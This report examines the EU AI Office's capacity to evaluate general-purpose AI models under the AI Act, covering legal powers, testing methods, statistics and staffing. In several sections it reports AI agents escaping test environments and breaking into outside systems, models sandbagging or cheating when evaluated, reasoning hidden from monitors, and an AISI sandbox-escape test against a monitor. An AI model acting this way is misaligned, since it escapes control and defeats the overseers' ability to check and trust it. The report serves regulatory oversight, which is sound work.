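# Scientific evaluation capacity in AI regulators and its effect on enforcement

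## What AI regulators have to assess and who can do it

Scientific evaluation capacity is an AI regulator's ability to obtain technical evidence about what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. It requires scientists, computing resources, test methods and access to the model. Some laws now impose duties that depend on such properties of a model, and a regulator that cannot examine those properties has to rely on the company that built the model or on someone else who has examined it.

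The European Union is the most developed case. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, exercises powers under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The state testing bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models but cannot penalise anyone.

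### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products (*Article 55*, Future of Life Institute edition). The examples in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini.

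Generality has no agreed unit, so the European Commission uses training computation as a proxy, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large data set. The criterion is only indicative, so the rules may exclude a narrow model above the threshold or cover a versatile one below it.

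A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives as examples incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights.

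The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this group. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is still less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The second way is for the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon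 de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for that decision, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used.

Officials can apply a compute threshold on paper, using one number from the provider and no laboratory. But training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, and the relation shifts as training methods improve. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July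 2026 still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations. As more models pass the threshold, it becomes less useful for identifying those that deserve attention, and regulators have to rely on evidence of capability instead.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes the broader criticism that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a proxy for how little anyone knows about these models. That seems too strong for the question of which providers have extra duties, since the compute figure settles most cases. The criticism is more persuasive about later decisions, because the AI Office has to judge whether a particular model's risk is serious enough to justify an order, and the Act has no figure that settles this.

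### What providers must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* also requires them to inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

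Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

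Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not signed. A company that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission must then judge whether they are adequate. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

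A model kept in-house may still be covered by the rules. The Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that in-house models are exempt. These models are the hardest for a regulator to assess, because outsiders cannot try out a model the company has never released.

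Under the Act, the provider evaluates its own model first. The regulator's scientific work starts with checking whether the provider's tests were sound, and sometimes includes running new ones.

### Evaluation, audit and enforcement

Discussions of AI oversight often run together three activities that need different people and produce different things.

Model evaluation is structured testing of a model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. For example, a team might give a model a copy of a vulnerable computer network and measure how often the model breaks in. The result is a measurement with some uncertainty.

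An audit examines the company, including how it assigns responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code under which a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people who hold these responsibilities must have adequate staff, money, information and computing resources, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. An auditor can check these things through organisation charts, budgets and interviews without examining the model, so a well-organised company could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

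Enforcement is a legal act in which an authority finds that a company has broken a rule and imposes a consequence, such as an order or a fine. The authority needs the legal power to do this and proof that will stand up in court.

An incident from July 2026 shows the difference between testing a model, auditing its developer and deciding whether the developer broke the law. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models got out of its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Testers could establish how readily those models would do it again. Auditors could find out who at OpenAI had approved the test environment and whether that person had the authority to stop the test. Neither finding would settle whether OpenAI had infringed the AI Act, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information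 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

### The information problem

The provider knows its model better than anyone else because it has the training records, internal test results, incident logs and unreleased versions. It also gains from a favourable finding, which can spare it costly safeguards, a delayed launch or a fine.

A company that tests its own model can distort the evidence without lying, because it chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to make the model fail, and which results to report in detail. When testers find no dangerous capability, the model may not have one or the testers may have stopped early, and an outsider who sees only the report has difficulty telling which.

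Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed documents, as did Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

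There is still a case for relying on cooperation. Providers deal with the AI Office repeatedly and have a reputation to protect, and engineers who are talking freely will explain more than lawyers answering a questionnaire. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. The Act also penalises misleading answers, but the threat works only if the regulator has some chance of noticing them, which requires a source other than the provider. Some of those sources cost little to run. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model. These can reveal that something has gone wrong, but they are less likely to establish how capable a model is,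 which requires testing.

### Four places where the capacity can sit

A regulator can test AI systems in-house, with scientists, computing resources and test methods under its own direction. The AI Office's safety team, for instance, had 38 people in July 2026. In-house testing lets the regulator choose what to test, repeat the test later, and keep the knowledge when the case closes.

The European Commission can also appoint outside specialists to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission may choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel or by public procurement. It must consider their ties to providers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The experts use the Commission's powers of access, which can extend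 to everything the provider's own employees can reach.

Separate state institutes, such as AISI and CAISI, are also public, but they answer to a different part of government from the enforcer, or exist where there is no enforcer. They can pool their methods across borders. Christoph points to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea. A regulator does not commission the findings it receives from an institute and may not be free to use them.

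The remaining option is an external evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the model under an arrangement with the provider. The closest such arrangement is an embedded evaluation, in which the evaluator has employee-like access to models, staff and documents over an extended period. The regulator sees only what the evaluator publishes or the provider passes on, unless it demands more.

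| Where the capacity sits | Who selects the evaluators | Who pays | Who controls access to the model | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, if the law lets it compel access | Regulator |
| Appointed experts | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, on the same condition | Regulator |
| Separate state institute | Government | Government | Usually the provider, by agreement | Institute, within the terms of the agreement |
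| External evaluators | Provider, with the evaluator's consent | Provider, or the evaluator's own funders | Provider | Depends on the contract |

For enforcement, who controls an evaluator's access probably matters more than who pays the evaluator. An evaluator with its own funding still depends on the provider's goodwill if the provider can end its access, and a finding that the provider could have prevented is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. However, an external evaluator already working inside a company may learn of a problem months before a regulator has grounds to ask about it.

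### The Commission's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Act requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers described below took effect on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's text of *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider must supply, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked additional questions of providers of models with systemic risk.

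*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do this only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code.

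The measures the Commission can order depend partly on those tests. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the duties common to all providers. It may also request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern", or request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman described recall in September 2026 as a step for extreme cases. If the AI Office cannot carry out or commission a credible evaluation, it therefore cannot properly use the mitigation power, which is the one best suited to a dangerous model, and has to choose between persuasion and much less targeted measures. Providers may also offer commitments, which the Commission can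 make binding before closing the matter, but somebody has to judge whether the proposed safeguards would work.

Accounts of the fines differ. Christoph gives a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for most infringements and a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The European Commission's text of *Article 101*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, contains no lower tier. A single ceiling, 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, applies to all four grounds:

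- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

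The maximum fine for refusing access affects regulators' ability to get information from companies. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. If the ceiling for refusing access had been 1%, a company of that size that expected an evaluation to go badly could have shut the evaluators out and cut the maximum fine it faced on that count by two thirds. Under the actual text, the maximum fine for refusal is the same as for the infringement it might conceal. The actual fine could be lower. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and hear the provider before it decides, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

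## How a technical assessment of a model is carried out

In a technical assessment, evaluators turn a legal duty into a question that tests can answer, run the tests, and report the result in a form that can support a decision. For example, the AI Office might need to determine whether a new model could break into a company's computer network with little human help, and whether the provider's safeguards would stop an ordinary customer from using it that way. The work has eight steps, which need different people and different degrees of access.

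| Step | Skills | Computing resources | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk and the legal question | Law, knowledge of cyberattacks | None | Provider's documentation |
| Define a threshold | Knowledge of cyberattacks, statistics | None | Provider's own risk criteria |
| Obtain access | Software engineering, information security | Secure connection and storage | The version on sale and one with few safeguards |
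| Build or borrow tests | Security specialists, software engineers, people to attempt the tasks | Servers for the test networks | Little, since older models will do for trial runs |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Machine-learning engineering | Heavy: many long runs, sometimes extra training | Written reasoning, settings, ideally the right to retrain |
| Test the safeguards | Skilled attackers | Moderate | The version on sale, exactly as customers get it |
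| Analyse the results | Statistics, patient reading of logs | Light | Complete records of every run |
| Write the finding | Science and law together | None | Permission to use the evidence |

### From a legal duty to a testable question

The two purposes of an evaluation under Article 92, checking compliance and investigating systemic risk, require different tests. Assessors can check whether the provider evaluated its model properly by repeating part of the provider's work and comparing the results. However careful the provider was, they need their own tests to find out whether the model is dangerous. A team that starts before deciding which purpose its tests should serve can spend months on results that help with neither.

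Choosing what to test was easier with earlier AI. A system that predicts loan defaults does one task, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that general-purpose models have no single task to test against. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people give these models. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should address uses and impacts rather than models. The AI Act does regulate models, so assessors have to define what to test by writing a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they already know, which tools they have and what damage they could do. The usual mistake is to skip the scenario and pick whichever risk already has a convenient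 test.

The next step is to set a threshold, before any test runs, for what result would be unacceptable. In the network case, the threshold might be that the model takes over at least one test network in ten without help. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie safeguards to test results in this way, and under the Code of Practice, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator will therefore often start from a threshold that the company under review wrote, and must first decide whether it is reasonable.

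Thresholds are unreliable when someone sets them after seeing the results, or so close to the point of danger that ordinary measurement error can hide a breach. The template safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls for safety margins to allow for error and for attackers who are more skilled than the testers.

### Access and tests

With black-box access, assessors send prompts and read answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals and more information from the provider. White-box access also includes the model's parameters. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code's requirements for external evaluators, adequate access can include the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it works), its scores for each possible next word, its written reasoning and the version with the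 fewest safeguards. The last item matters a good deal in the network case, because if assessors see only the version on sale and it refuses to attack, they cannot tell whether it could have succeeded.

Assessors often get the wrong version of the model, or get the right one too late to do much testing. Even a willing provider has to assign staff to supervise them, and a long evaluation can conflict with a launch date. A short evaluation leaves assessors no time to fix a broken test and run it again.

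Tests come in several kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, skilled people attack the model or try to misuse it. A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it, or with one model than with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot uplift study in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active work to speed up a piece of training software. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A regulator could use the same design to find out whether novices with a model get further into a test network than novices without one, though recruiting enough novices takes time.

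Tests are expensive to build because someone has to establish how hard each task is. For its best-known measure, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. If a regulator wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, or nearly two years of one person's time, before testing any model.

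Borrowing evaluation tools and tests costs less than building them. AISI publishes a free toolkit called Inspect for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began releasing more of the software behind its own tests. However, borrowed tests risk contamination. If the questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. A provider that knows the test can also tune its model or safeguards to it.

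### Drawing out what the model can do

A model's score depends heavily on how testers set it up. Elicitation means getting the model to show the full range of what it can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the Code's examples of elicitation methods: more computation per answer, looser rate limits, better prompts, useful tools, extra training, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). Signatories must match the elicitation effort that a realistic misuser could manage.

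METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine for one established evaluation. Staff first connect to the model and learn how it behaves. They then try out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. After that, they move to a larger, separate test set, to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks that count. They run each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check whether the model ran out of computation or found a way to score without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though it covers only one type of measurement and the team already has the tests.

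When an assessment fails, it is usually because the evaluators stopped before finding out what the model can do. Weak prompts, missing tools and limited computing power make a model look less capable than it is, so a careless test tends to favour the provider. A model can also raise its score by cheating, so human reviewers have to read the logs as well as count successes.

A model may also underperform on purpose, since models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance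 checklist" gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. This evidence is useful, but part of it depends on the provider's answers, which a regulator would want a way to check.

### Testing the safeguards

A capable model may still pose little risk if its safeguards hold, so assessors also test the version on sale by trying to get round its safeguards. They can measure how strong the safeguards are by how long an expert takes to do this. The UK government said when announcing AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI that the time its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

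An assessment of safeguards is more useful if it reports how much effort an attacker would need to bypass them, rather than a pass or fail, because "no bypass found" means little if the testers were inexperienced or had only a few days. Assessors can also test the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which measured how readily its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests. The result was a poor guide to the risk because anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards with a little training.

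### What fifty failures prove

Suppose the model makes 50 attempts to take over a test network and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries on average would still fail all 50 attempts 36% of the time.

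The risk implied by a 5.8% success rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts against similar targets has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The assumption that attempts are independent may also be wrong. METR found that on tasks which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task can add little information. If the 50 attempts were five tries at each of ten networks, then in the extreme case, where all five tries at a network always end the same way, the assessors would have ten observations instead of 50, and the upper bound would rise from 6% to 26%.

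Running more attempts does not correct for poor elicitation. The statistical bound accounts for chance, but not for testers forgetting to provide a tool or never receiving a version of the model.

### Writing a finding that a lawyer can use

Lawyers need a finding that is more specific than "the model appears safe" and easier to use than a 200-page set of logs. In the network case, the assessors might report that in 50 attempts on ten networks, this version of the model, with these tools and this computing budget, took over none. They might add that the data are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, or 26% if attempts at the same network tend to have the same result. They would also state which threshold they had set in advance, which other explanations they had ruled out and how, and what they could not test. How strong the proof must be is a legal matter, but scientists who know which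 questions will decide the case can design the tests to address them.

Scientists tend to go wrong here by answering a question other than the legal one, or by adding so many caveats that their findings are unclear. Lawyers can also do damage by cutting the caveats and leaving a claim that the provider's experts will discredit.

Confidentiality is another problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator that relied on such a document would know the assessors' conclusions but would be unable to show why they reached them.

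### Four standards for judging an evaluation

Paskov and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2024, when evaluators had no agreed standards, and proposed four.

Internal validity is the extent to which results are true within the test setting and not caused by flaws in the method. If rewording the instructions doubles the number of networks the model breaks into, the test has measured the wording as well as the model. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which question phrasing substantially changed benchmark results, and another case in which the same test gave noisy results over ten runs. Their remedies come mostly from ordinary experimental science: adequate sample sizes, significance tests, randomised question order and evidence that the test data did not leak into training.

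External validity is the extent to which the results predict behaviour outside the test. A model that takes over a small, undefended practice network may fail against a real company with an alert security team, or may do better when used by a criminal who has spent months on the scaffolding. The standard calls for experts in the field to help design the test, for strong elicitation, and for a record of how the test environment differs from the real one. METR (2026) shows that results can generalise poorly even between kinds of computer work. Models could handle tasks of about the same length in mathematics as in software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

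Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. This requires continued access to the model as well as careful notes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite by 34%, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Differences between the new and old estimates came mainly from the changed tasks and random noise. A regulator that may have to defend a result years later should ask the provider to preserve the exact version of the model it tested.

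An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without much rebuilding. Portability matters under the AI Act because the provider, the AI Office and experts appointed by the Commission may all need to test the same model. AISI built Inspect partly to make evaluations portable.

The EU has since adopted most of this. The Code of Practice of July 2025 requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in model evaluations and defines it as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, in wording close to the 2024 definitions. The Code does not list portability, but some of its examples of how to show reproducibility partly cover it, such as giving the AI Office evaluation code and data securely and using publicly available tools. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers detailed practices for these three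 standards, from design to documentation, and METR's template framework repeats the standards.

Leaving out portability was probably a mistake from the regulator's point of view. A provider can meet the other standards with a test that runs only on its own systems, and the AI Office would then have to rebuild the test or watch the provider run it. The omission matters less if the Office uses its powers to demand the code, but the Office still needs engineers who can make that code work.

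Paskov and colleagues also warned that fixed standards could do harm in a field that changes this fast, a warning that looks justified two years later. They proposed a taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's "time horizon" is among the most carefully built measures of AI capability, and models have repeatedly approached the upper limit of what it can measure. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts that a model succeeds half the time. The error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but by March 2026 they were far wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long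 tasks to distinguish a strong model from a very strong one. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model. METR (2026) tried reasonable alternatives to its method and found that most of them lowered recent estimates of the 50% horizon, while estimates for 80% reliability often rose. An academic can publish the whole range, but an enforcer whose threshold falls within it has to explain why it chose one statistical model over another, and the provider will prefer whichever puts it on the favorable side of the threshold.

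METR then built harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. These longer tasks extend the scale for work that a computer can mark. METR also set tasks that need judgement and had its researchers score the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Many scenarios that worry regulators, such as a long campaign of manipulation, are of this kind.

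AISI has also found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Evaluators depend on it because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it cheated or held back. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight could erode. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports what pre-release tests have shown since then. Many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

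*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (ifeng, 2026), a Chinese press account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A reviewer who reads the written reasoning therefore sees less of what led to the answer. Models also sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

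A success rate can mislead if it is reported without its denominator, as an AISI experiment shows. AISI asked models to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. With refusals included, the figure is about 16%. The 45% figure is the better guide to what the model can do, while the 16% figure measures how often it escaped undetected when asked.

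These problems will make it increasingly difficult for regulators to certify that a model is safe, though they can still establish that one is dangerous. If a model takes over the test network and reviewers confirm that it did so without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, assessors now have to consider that the model may have recognised the test, that they may not have tried hard enough to draw out the ability, or that the model's written reasoning may have left out something important.

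### How many scientists this takes

Suppose a regulator assesses 12 models a year in five risk areas, and each area takes 20 person-weeks per model, for example four people for five weeks. The total is 12 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 person-weeks a year. If each scientist works 42 weeks a year after leave and training, the regulator needs roughly 29 full-time scientists. The 20 person-weeks are an assumption, and the staffing estimate depends heavily on the inputs.

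| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, 5 areas, 20 person-weeks per area | 1,200 | 29 |
| The same, with ready-made tests (10 person-weeks) | 600 | 14 |
| The same, with mostly new tests (30 person-weeks) | 1,800 | 43 |
| 15 models, 20 person-weeks per area | 1,500 | 36 |
| 24 models, 20 person-weeks per area | 2,400 | 57 |
| 4 models in full, 8 screened at 4 person-weeks per area | 560 | 13 |

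Twelve models a year is a reasonable guess. AISI reports that it studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, an average of more than 15 a year, though not all in equal depth. As the last row of the table shows, the most effective way to reduce the staff needed is to screen most models briefly and test only a few in full. This works only if the screening reliably identifies the models that need full testing.

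At peak times, the regulator also needs more staff than the annual average suggests. One full assessment takes 100 person-weeks, so finishing it in six weeks requires about 17 people. If two providers release major models in the same month, the regulator needs about 33, more than its whole staff in the base case. These figures exclude managers, lawyers, security staff and the engineers who keep the computers running, which matters when comparing them with the 38 people in the AI Office's safety team.

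AI systems may reduce the work involved. METR already uses them to flag suspicious runs, and they could write much of the test software. Designing the tests looks harder to delegate to them. In METR's November work, researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". At that rate the limitation may not last, but a regulator would then have to decide whether to let a provider's model design the tests for that provider's next model.

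### What a regulator can contract out

Contractors can do most of the work of an assessment. They can build test networks, recruit people to attempt the tasks, run the model thousands of times, try to break its safeguards and calculate the statistical uncertainty in the results. Specialist firms may well do some of this better than civil servants, particularly where the work needs rare skills for only a few weeks a year. A regulator would struggle to keep specialists in biology or nuclear security busy, for example.

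The regulator has to choose the risk and the legal question itself, because that choice determines whom it investigates and for what. It must decide whether the threshold is acceptable, since it will have to defend that threshold in public. It also needs to judge whether the elicitation was good enough. Only someone who has done similar work is likely to notice that a contractor's scaffold was poor or that the runs ended too soon.

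The regulator could hire a second contractor to check the first, which would catch many errors and is probably worth the money in a major case. But two competent teams can disagree for good reasons, as METR's comparison of statistical models shows, and someone at the regulator then has to decide which result to act on. The same official must judge whether a provider's objection that the test was unrealistic is sound or a delaying tactic.

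A regulator that contracts out work therefore needs fewer scientists of its own, but still needs some. If contractors did three quarters of the 1,200 person-weeks, the remaining 300 would still occupy about seven scientists. These scientists would have to be senior enough to overrule a contractor, and would need to do some testing themselves to stay competent, such as rerunning a sample of each contractor's work.

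## Scientific staff inside the regulator: the EU AI Office

Since early 2024 the European Commission has been building a team that can run such assessments and check contractors' work. The AI Office's safety unit now has about 40 people. Much of the criticism of the Office is about whether that is enough and why hiring has taken so long.

### How the Office is organised

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the AI Office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than making it an independent agency. The Office operates under that department's annual management plan. Its scientific tasks are to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, and carry out evaluations when it investigates possible infringements.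 It must also promote the use of AI in the European economy.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units in the Office. The two that matter most for enforcement are Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. The other four work on robotics and research, innovation policy, socially useful applications of AI, and health, so the Office's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people can examine a model. When the Commission announced the structure, Eunews (2024) described the safety unit's job as identifying the systemic risks of very capable models, finding ways to mitigate them, and working out how to test the models.

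A Lead Scientific Adviser guides the Office. The adviser's job is to ensure that the Office evaluates models to a high scientific standard, according to the Commission's May 2024 announcement, reproduced by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY. The Commission took about two years to fill the post. In June 2024 it had neither an adviser nor a head of AI Safety, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to recruit the adviser from outside the EU institutions. They thought it very unlikely that the institutions already employed a suitable scientist, and expected other researchers to stay away from an Office without a well-qualified leader.

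In 2026 the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office. He supports the scientific assessment of general-purpose models and the Office's work on innovation and testing, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He researches the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. Verification usually aims to prove that a system will stay within set limits, a more demanding standard than the tests regulators now run on language models. Abate is an outsider, as Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but he comes from a university, while the early UK and US hires they admired had worked at leading AI companies.

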